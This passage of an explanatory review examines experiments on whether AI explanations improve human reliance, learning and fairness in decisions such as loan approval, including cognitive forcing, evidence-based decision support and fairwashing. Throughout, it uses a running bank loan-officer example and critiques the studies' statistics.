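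*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites another meta-analysis that did find a significant performance benefit, though the benefit seemed to depend on the explanation, the task and the user's expertise.

The relative skill of people and AI mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one example from Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, and 81% accurate on the birds alone and 90% with the AI.

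Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, knowing about birds may improve someone's reliance more than knowing about the AI. This might also explain why people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment handled the AI's errors better on book reviews, where they could easily see the right answer.

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) studied trust, rather than the reliance and decisions that may follow from it. Across 90 studies, they found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate, but it corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

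This result shows how much people trusted the systems, but not whether that trust was warranted. Extra trust is useful if people had been rejecting good advice and harmful if they had already been accepting too much advice. The two meta-analyses are therefore compatible, because explanations could make people trust AI slightly more without improving their decisions on average.

### Feeling that one understands

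Language models can put a technical chart into plain language or answer questions about it, which should make it easier to understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a decision from eleven facts about the applicant, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their decision. Some explored explanations on a dashboard, while others got them through a conversation, for instance by asking for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

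The conversation improved understanding and trust only slightly compared with the dashboard. Both groups clearly relied on the AI too much, and using a language model to run the conversation made this worse. Most measures of understanding and trust correlated strongly with how people relied on the AI, but people who relied on it more did not always do so appropriately.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. An officer who can ask the system anything and always gets a fluent answer might easily develop this illusion.

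Truss and colleagues measured only self-reported understanding and trust. They showed 128 people seven charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, once with and once without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works", and their trust in its prediction, from 1 to 5. The written explanations raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier test with 63 people and an older language model found similar gains.

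In a statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. As Truss and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show that understanding caused the trust, because they did not vary understanding separately. The same people gave both ratings about the same page, so anything that made the page seem clearer or more professional could have raised both.

The wording could also have raised participants' trust in a prediction without helping them understand the heatmap. The researchers had instructed the language model to end with how the system helps its users and to mention any improvements in accuracy. Its explanation of a circuit-board inspection ended with a statement that heatmaps had raised the share of defects inspectors found from 82% to 93%.

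Ratings like these can't show whether a person could predict the model, notice when it was wrong or decide when to follow it. In Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment, many people said they understood the AI, though their group could hardly predict its answers. Truss and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of an illusion of understanding, and recommend that designers of high-stakes systems also use comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

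### Measuring understanding and reliance in the same people

To find out whether understanding improves reliance, researchers need to measure both what each person understands about the model and how well that person relies on it. The first two house-price experiments came close, because participants both predicted the model's output and used the model. But the experiments compared group averages and included only two apartments on which the model made large errors.

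A bank could run a fuller version with its own loan officers and old loans whose outcomes it knows:

1. Every officer judges some applications without the model, which measures her skill at lending.
2. The bank randomly assigns officers to practise with the model's scores and explanations, with the scores alone, or without the model for the same amount of time.
3. Every officer predicts the model's scores for new applications, including some that it gets wrong.
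4. Every officer decides on further applications, first alone and then with the model's advice. A random half also see explanations at this stage.

Half the officers should do the fourth step before the third, in case guessing the model's scores makes them more likely to accept those scores later. The model's errors also need to follow a pattern that officers could learn, such as misjudging newly self-employed applicants.

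The test also needs many cases where the model is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, 30 applications include only six pieces of wrong advice. If an officer would get four of those six right on her own, the bank has only four chances to see whether she keeps her correct answer when the model contradicts it. With 100 applications, it would have about 13. Adding extra errors would shorten the test, but officers might then trust the model less than they would in normal work.

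If understanding improves reliance, the officers who predict the model best should accept more of its right advice and reject more of its wrong advice than equally skilled lenders who predict it less well. If explanations mainly persuade, officers who see them in the last step will accept more advice of both kinds, however well they can predict the model. If explanations help by making answers easier to check, officers will reject more wrong advice while the explanations are on the screen, even if they can't predict the model, and will lose that advantage when the bank removes them.

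## Whether making people think is worth the effort it costs them

In the maze experiments, a highlighted path reduced over-reliance because it was easy to check. Few explanations of a loan score are as easy to check. To catch a bad score, a loan officer usually has to read the application, form her own view and work out why the model disagrees. That work could also make her a better lender, since she learns little from just accepting an answer.

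A pleasant, fast tool spares its user the work of thinking through each file. If that thinking takes two extra minutes per file, forty files take an extra 80 minutes. Someone who puts usability first sees the added time as a drawback, while someone who puts calibrated reliance or learning first may want the user to spend it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the extra thinking achieves, and in several experiments it achieved less than the designers hoped.

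### Making people ask, answer first or wait

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, designs that make people think before they can accept advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. Hospitals already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements.

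The 199 participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They made each choice from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and listed four substitutes. Its explanation showed how similar each substitute was in flavour and how much it would reduce the carbohydrate. For a quarter of the meals, the AI suggested removing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

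The forcing designs changed when people saw the advice and explanation, but not what these contained:

- On demand: people saw them only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people answered first, then saw them and could change their answer.
- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

In the comparison conditions, people either had no AI help or saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. One version of the immediate advice also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low.

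| Result | No AI | Immediate advice and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Best replacement made, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best replacement made, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of meals for which people removed the right ingredient. But people without AI still did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half the harm from bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

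Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. If it helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it probably hurt when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the rounded averages implies that, with correct advice, people removed the right ingredient from about 72% of meals when they saw the advice at once and about 67% with forcing. This suggests that forcing made people more independent without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. That could still suit a bank that loses far more by following a bad score than by ignoring a good one.

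This experiment's ratings are weak evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most, though later papers often cite it for that claim. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with forcing, their trust at 3.91 and 3.72, and the difficulty of the task at 2.86 and 2.84. The only significant difference was in complexity, which they rated higher for the forcing designs. The stronger evidence is that higher ratings for trust and preference were correlated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. Some of that correlation may reflect the participants more than the designs, because a person who trusts any AI will follow more bad advice whatever the design.

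Buçinca and colleagues also measured Need for Cognition, or how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split participants into a higher and a lower half. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised how often participants removed the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. For the complete replacement, only the higher half improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the lower half went from 3% to 6%. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already do better, and so could widen the gap between them and others. That conclusion is less certain because both halves improved by similar amounts at removing the right ingredient.

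The people who enjoyed effort more were also the only ones who trusted and liked forcing significantly less than immediate advice. A bank therefore can't assume that forcing fails to help the officers who complain about it.

### Forcing when the AI writes the text

Many people now edit an AI's text instead of accepting or rejecting a single prediction. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested forcing in this kind of work, though they studied AI help in general, not explanations of it. They asked 34 employees of a large company to prepare answers to staff questions about topics such as maternity leave and travel. A language model drafted each answer, and the employee checked it against a company document and edited it. Four of the eight drafts contained plausible statements that the document didn't support.

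Each participant used one kind of support for half of the tasks. Before seeing the draft, some wrote their own answer and some read the document. Others saw highlights on the document's sentences that most resembled the draft, which is closer to a reading aid than to forcing.

The finished answers averaged 5.77 out of 6 for quality when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it contained false content. None of the three kinds of support significantly reduced this drop in quality.

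However, they had little over-reliance to prevent. People used the AI's text in about 92% of the tasks with sound drafts but only 13% of those with false ones. The false drafts also answered different questions, which may have been harder. With only about eleven people using each kind of support, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Individual answers show more clearly how forcing can fail. One participant, who had to write an answer before seeing the AI's draft, said they did not have the information, then replaced this honest answer with the draft's unsupported claim that benefits might be reduced. Another kept the AI's false statement and added the correct one after it, so an employee would read that they could use the company credit card for a private hotel stay, and then that they should book with their own card. A loan officer could contradict herself in a similar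 way when writing the reasons for a refusal.

Forcing people to think on some tasks may also affect how they handle tasks where they can skip that step. On those tasks, participants assigned to write first used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for those assigned to highlights. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that the write-first group was making up for the extra effort. The difference was not statistically significant, but a bank that forces officers to think about some files should check whether they think less about the rest.

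The kind of thinking may matter as well as the amount. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it, and participants had to say what was wrong with them. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step.

Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

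People who looked for assumptions missed the planted faults significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the best at reducing over-reliance. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so this result shows only that one question did better than the other. In an analysis that adjusted for the task and for people's traits, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. These contradictory results are poor evidence that either question is worth the time it takes.

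Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but doing so did not measurably improve their feedback. A bank that chose its forcing questions by asking officers what they found helpful might therefore add work without catching more mistakes.

### Evidence for each option instead of advice

Cognitive forcing delays the AI's recommendation or makes people work before they accept it. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes removing the recommendation instead. He compares two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most decision support resembles Bluster, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". Miller thinks cognitive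 forcing only delays Bluster's advice.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible conditions as plausible for the patient. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. She can then examine the other two in the same way and make the diagnosis herself.

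The argument for this design starts from how experts work. They often use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives evidence only for the answer it recommends doesn't help much with that search.

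Miller intends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. When he described the two friends in a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence. But choosing Prudence there took no effort, and Miller thinks people may like such tools less once they have to use them. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

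Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. Their tool calculated how strongly each fact about the house supported each price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | this band) ÷ P(fact | the other bands)]

Suppose 40% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 10% of the others. Being very well built then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a high price. If 5% of high-priced houses and 20% of the others are very old, being very old has a weight of about −1.4, so it counts against a high price by the same amount.

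One group saw the AI's recommended band and the evidence about it. The second saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third saw the evidence about all three bands, also without a recommendation. For the second and third groups, over-reliance means giving the same wrong answer as the AI, and under-reliance means giving a different answer from the AI when it was right. The Brier score measures the gap between the probabilities people gave and the right answers, so lower is better.

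| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence about the hidden recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three bands | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

People who saw all the evidence made significantly better judgements than either of the other groups, and took no longer. Here, changing the explanation's content reduced over-reliance without the delay caused by forcing people to think.

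The result depends partly on how bad the AI was, because the researchers chose houses on which it was wrong half the time. Compared with the recommendation, the full evidence cut over-reliance by about 20.6 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. If those rates stayed the same with a better AI whose accuracy was p, the benefit would outweigh the harm only when

(1 − p) × 20.6 > p × 6.6

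This is true only if p is below about 76%. That figure is generous because it assumes that everyone who avoided the AI's wrong answer found the right one. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, but a bank whose model is right 90% of the time can't assume the improvement.

The evidence could also mislead. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, everything about one house pointed to a medium price. Everyone who saw the full evidence chose medium, but the house's actual price was high.

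Kornowicz (2024) got a much less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Participants could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. The group that tested Miller's proposal could click to see evidence for and against a high income.

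| Support | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The group that could request evidence had the worst average score, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than people with no AI or only a recommendation, but ratings of mental workload did not differ. About 63% of those who could request evidence opened all of it in every round.

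Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues showed all the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz made people ask for it. Kornowicz's AI was only slightly more accurate than people working alone, so there was little to gain from any kind of support. Because Le and colleagues had no group without AI, their experiment can't show whether people did better with the evidence than they would have alone.

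The number of options may matter too. With three price bands, people can learn that the evidence for two of them is almost equally strong. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so evidence against one is evidence for the other, and Miller's design would look much like the officer's usual bar chart with the 34% removed. It would add more if the officer had several real choices, such as a smaller loan, a longer term or a request for more documents.

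### Better decisions now or more skill later

A design that protects people from bad advice doesn't necessarily teach them anything. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation is one of the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance, but people learned little from it in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments. They learned more when they saw an explanation with no recommendation. However, when Le and colleagues also hid the recommendation, people missed 41% of the AI's right answers.

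The difference may come from how easily people could get from the explanation to an answer. People could almost read the answer off the nutrition facts. Le and colleagues' participants had to guess which price band their chart of evidence was about, and many ignored the chart and used their own knowledge of houses. Effort probably helps people learn only if they can use what they are shown.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) let a program choose what kind of help to give and when. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward. The offline version learns from existing records instead of experimenting on people.

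The records came from 142 people who had recommended exercises for fictitious clients. Each time, they received one of four kinds of AI support chosen at random, including an explanation without a recommendation and help on request. The program also took into account how unsure the AI was and how much each person enjoyed mental effort. The researchers trained one version to maximise correct answers while people had the AI's support, a second to maximise correct answers on later questions, and a third to balance the two.

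They tested the results in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people using the version trained for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those with any other support, and could even do better than either people or the AI alone. The version trained for learning was much less successful, teaching people significantly more than the accuracy version only in the smaller experiment, and only among those who enjoyed effort less.

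Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons. The program received feedback after every decision on whether the answer was right, but it had much weaker information about what helped people learn. Also, none of the kinds of support it could choose from reliably taught people. A better option for such a program might be the comparisons with a likely wrong answer that some of the same researchers tested in 2025. Buçinca and colleagues varied the whole form of support, so their study of the program doesn't show how much the explanations themselves contributed to either result.

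The records also showed that when help was offered on request, people who enjoyed effort less were unlikely to ask for it. A button meant to encourage thought may therefore leave them without help.

### How reliance and lost skill can reinforce each other

Losing skill can make people rely on an AI more, because decisions then take them more effort. The cost-benefit calculation from the maze experiments shows how. Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents to the officer, the model is right 80% of the time, and she is always right when she judges a file herself. Judging the file herself then gains her an average of 10 cents over accepting the model's answer, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 10 cents' worth of effort. While she is skilled, it takes her 8 cents' worth. If she lost enough skill that it took more than 10, she would do better to rely on the model.

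The bank then buys a better model, which is right 90% of the time. Judging a file herself is now worth at most 5 cents of effort, so she accepts the scores. After a year without practice, the same judgement takes her 12 cents' worth of effort. The economy changes and the model's accuracy falls back to 80%, so judging a file is again worth up to 10 cents of effort. An officer in practice would start judging files again, but she would not, because it takes her more effort than it is worth. The less she practises, the more effort each judgement takes, and the more reason she has to keep accepting the scores.

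The bank example is an illustration, not an experimental result. The logic-puzzle study described earlier is consistent with one part of it, the link between people's own reasoning and their later skill. But that study looked at AI help in general, so it doesn't show whether explanations would slow the officer's loss of skill. If explanations made scores easy to check, she might keep catching errors but still lose the ability to judge a file from scratch.

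### When the effort is worth asking for

Extra effort is wasted if it doesn't help with the case, as seems to have happened to the tutors who read an AI's written reasons. A slower decision is not evidence of a better one, so a designer who wants people to think has to test what the thinking achieves.

Sometimes better design removes the conflict. Highlighting the path in the maze made errors easier to see, and people learned more from the comparisons in the exercise experiment with no significant loss of accuracy.

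The conflict is real when nobody can detect the error without working through the case, as with a newly self-employed applicant whose prospects depend on details the model ignores. The bank then has to decide which files to spend the time on. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and Ashktorab and colleagues suggest reserving it for cases where the AI is not highly confident.

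Suppose a bank has 1,000 files and its model scores 50 of them wrongly. The bank could force officers to think about every file, or only about the 100 with the least certain scores, 30 of which are wrong. Assume this takes two minutes per file and, as the meal experiment implies, raises officers' accuracy by 19 percentage points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the model is right.

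| Effect of forcing | All 1,000 files | The 100 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra right decisions when the model is wrong | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Extra wrong decisions when the model is right | 47.5 | 3.5 |
| Extra time | 33 hours | 3.3 hours |

Forcing officers to think about every file would do more harm than good here, unless following a bad score cost at least five times as much as rejecting a good one. Forcing them to think about only the least certain files would bring a small net gain and take a tenth of the time. The real effects on lenders could be very different. In particular, officers might do no better than the model on files that are hard for the model, however long they thought, as in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment.

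If the bank wants its officers to learn, they can practise on old loans instead of live applications. It could set aside an hour a week for loans with known outcomes, have officers judge each one before they see the score, and then show them what happened. This would still take time, but no customer would have to wait, and a wrong answer wouldn't lose the bank any money.

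## Whether explanations expose unfair decisions or hide them

People often say that explanations make AI-assisted decisions fairer. That could mean any of three claims:

- Explanations help people notice that a model is unfair.
- Explanations lead the people who use a model to make fairer decisions.
- Explanations make the process seem fair.

Whether people notice a model's bias, whether they think the model is fair, and whether their decisions are fair are separate questions. A loan officer could notice that a model scores women lower because of their sex and still follow its recommendations. She could also think a biased model is fair because its explanations never mention sex.

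### Noticing an unfair model

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested which explanations make unfairness easiest to see. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS data from Florida to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, using race, age, the seriousness of the charge and past convictions. They trained a second version on data they had adjusted to remove most of the racial bias. Each of 160 online workers saw one version of the model and one kind of explanation.

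| Explanation | What people saw | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for how strongly each fact counts | The whole model |
| Demographic | The share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome | The whole model |
| Sensitivity | Changes that would reverse the prediction | One defendant |
| Similar cases | The share of matching past defendants who had the predicted outcome | One defendant |

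The workers rated the fairness of predictions about six defendants. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the unadjusted model's prediction.

People rated the unadjusted model as less fair than the adjusted one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. Explanations of one defendant's prediction exposed those cases better than explanations of the whole model. Sensitivity explanations were the most effective because they could show that a white defendant with the same record would have got a different prediction. But the third of participants who already thought it was fair to use race, or were neutral, did not rate the unadjusted model as any less fair.

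Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show how much people would have noticed without one. Noticing that a model uses race also differs from noticing that it is unfair. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) points out that leaving out race or sex doesn't guarantee fair outcomes, and that including them sometimes helps the disadvantaged group.

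A model can discriminate by sex without using sex as an input if it uses a proxy, a fact that indirectly reveals someone's sex. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations expose this too. In the study, 350 people predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The applications came from an American lending website, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented gender and trained models that were biased against women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. In every group, the model predicted on-time repayment for three in five men and two in five women.

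When the model used gender, bar charts showing each fact's contribution lowered its average fairness rating by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. When it used the university, the charts had no significant effect on the rating, although they showed that women's colleges counted against applicants. Some participants accepted how the model weighed colleges, and one complained that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". Without the charts, participants used their own ideas about which colleges were good.

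### How a biased model can look acceptable

An explanation can also hide bias when the model uses race or gender directly. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students clearly favored leaving out race and gender, and the facts they most wanted included were earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted.

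In the main test, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All three explanations matched at least 97% of the model's predictions.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the facts they wanted | 10% |
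| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with only the facts they wanted | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are too large to blame on chance.

The misleading explanations could match the model so closely because facts about people are correlated. Suppose a lending model refuses everyone from one ethnic group, and nearly all the applicants from that group live in one district. The rule "refuse people from this district" would reproduce almost all of the model's decisions without mentioning ethnicity. Rudin saw the opposite mistake in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which attributed the model's scores to race when other facts could have produced them. An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still make either mistake.

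Letting people ask questions may help expose unfair decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one student trusted the model.

Someone who wants to deceive an auditor can also design the model around the explanation method. LIME runs altered applications through a model, and many of them don't resemble any real applicant's. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a model can discriminate against real people but behave well on these artificial cases, so that LIME and SHAP make it look unbiased. Researchers call this fairwashing. A bank could also fairwash using only true counterfactuals. For example, it could tell a woman it refused about her credit use, but not that the model would have approved her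 if she were a man.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called AXE that uses only real cases. AXE takes the facts that an explanation ranks highest, finds the applicants most similar to this one on those facts, and checks whether the model's decisions for them predict its decision for this applicant. If the model relies on ethnicity and the explanation mentions only income, the prediction should often fail. AXE detected the attack on LIME and SHAP every time. But it would probably miss an explanation that named a near-perfect proxy for ethnicity, such as the applicant's district, because district would predict the model's decisions almost as well as ethnicity.

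*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on added explanations instead of inspecting the model. An auditor should therefore also compare approval and error rates between groups, because that comparison doesn't depend on how the bank explains its decisions.

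### Whether people decide more fairly

To test how explanations affect decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 people to judge whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. The AI got six biographies wrong, all in line with stereotypes. It mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

A third of the participants saw only the AI's advice. Another third also saw highlights on job-related words such as "faculty", and the rest saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two different models, but the researchers picked biographies on which both gave the same advice.

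| Result | Advice only | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

People rated the AI a point lower for fairness when they saw gendered words, although its advice was equally stereotyped in both groups. This is good evidence that an explanation can change how fair a process seems without changing what the AI recommends.

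People who rated the AI as least fair overrode 52% of its advice, compared with 31% among those who rated it as most fair. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's article for the University of Texas, reports that people overrode advice 4.5 percentage points more often with gendered highlights than with job-related ones, but were no better at choosing which advice to override.

With gendered highlights, the gap in error rates between women and men narrowed because participants mistook fewer women professors, but more men professors, for teachers. This made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates. However, the highlights did not help participants find the AI's mistakes, and the changes in how often they overrode the AI, which narrowed the gap, were only marginally significant. With job-related highlights, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men, and the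 gap grew. Reasons that looked relevant seem to have made stereotyped advice easier to accept.

Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment is even less encouraging. They measured fairness as the share of women whom participants expected to repay on time, divided by the share of men, so 1 means equal treatment. Each participant judged ten applications, then learned that the model's approval rate for women was only about 65% of its rate for men, below the 80% that American anti-discrimination guidance uses as a warning sign. Some of the participants who saw applicants' universities also got a chart showing which universities had mostly women students. All participants then judged ten more applications.

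| Comparison | Change when the model used gender | Change when it used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Learning of the bias, for people with explanations | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Learning of the bias and the link between university and gender, for people with explanations | – | +0.16 |
| Explanations and everything disclosed, compared with neither | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

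Explanations led people to accept fewer women, even when the charts had helped them notice that the model was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Disclosing the link between university and gender improved on explanations alone, but mostly by undoing harm that the explanations had caused. Everyone judged the second ten applications after the disclosure, so practice could account for some of the change.

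Whether the charts made decisions worse depends partly on the goal. A bank that measured only accuracy would have counted them as a success. In the artificial data, women repaid on time less often than men, so following the model made participants slightly more accurate.

The harm may also outlast the explanations. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and others in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after the researchers removed both the AI's predictions and the explanations.

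### The parole experiment

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a much more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They showed people how biased the AI was instead of explaining the reasons for its recommendation. A dotted line on a chart marked the size and direction of the AI's racial bias, and bars showed how much each fact contributed to that bias.

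The participants were 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each history across race and sex, so that no group was more likely to reoffend. A decision counted as right if the participant refused parole to someone who had gone on to reoffend or granted it to someone who hadn't.

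Daish and colleagues simulated the advice rather than using a real model, and made it right exactly half the time for every group. They generated the fairness explanations with random numbers and paired them evenly with the different kinds of advice, so the explanations contained no information about which advice to reject.

| Result | No AI | Advice | Advice and fairness explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
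| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Usability score (SUS), out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the gaps between groups fell by more than half. The fairness explanations made the system significantly less usable. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the explanations and 56.6% with them, not a significant difference. When asked about the charts, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

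Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer, and that participants must have been trying to counter the AI's bias. If this is right, a bank might accept the loss of usability in exchange for fairer decisions.

### Gaps that shrink by chance

However, each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with fairness explanations. The racial gap in accuracy is therefore based on 4 Black and 4 white candidates in the first condition, but 16 of each in the last.

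Small samples produce large gaps by chance. If you toss a coin four times with each hand, the shares of heads will differ by at least 50 percentage points 29% of the time. With 16 tosses for each hand, that happens less than 1% of the time. Daish and colleagues also used absolute gaps, which ignore which group did better, so that real biases in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out. But this also prevents chance gaps from cancelling out.

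Suppose a participant has no bias and judges each candidate correctly with probability p = 0.6, whatever the candidate's race. With n candidates in each group, the difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Its average size, ignoring direction, is about 0.80 times that:

expected gap ≈ 0.80 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

For n = 4 this gives 0.80 × √0.12 = 0.28, or 28 points.

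| Condition | Candidates in each group | Expected gap with no bias | Observed racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 28 points | 26.6 points |
| Advice | 8 | 20 points | 16.7 points |
| Advice and fairness explanation | 16 | 14 points | 11.1 points |

The formula is an approximation, but an exact calculation gives almost the same figures (26.7, 19.2 and 13.7). People with no racial bias and no interest in the explanations would have produced nearly the same pattern. The gaps with AI are slightly smaller than expected, perhaps because the advice was equally accurate for both groups, so someone who always followed it would have had no gap.

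The gap between men and women also fits this account, because it shrank about as much as the racial gap even though the explanations concerned only racial bias.

Daish and colleagues checked for this problem before the experiment. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many sets of artificial answers, and found that the variability from the different numbers of decisions was not significant. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. For 48 unbiased participants, the expected fall of 13 points between the first and last conditions is nearly four times its standard error, so it would usually be significant in an ordinary test. Perhaps the simulation used gaps that could be positive or negative, which average zero for unbiased people however many decisions they make.

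Auditors of models face the same difficulty. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups are statistically biased and can be badly misleading when some groups are small. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes one correction, which measures the variance between groups and subtracts the part expected from sampling error.

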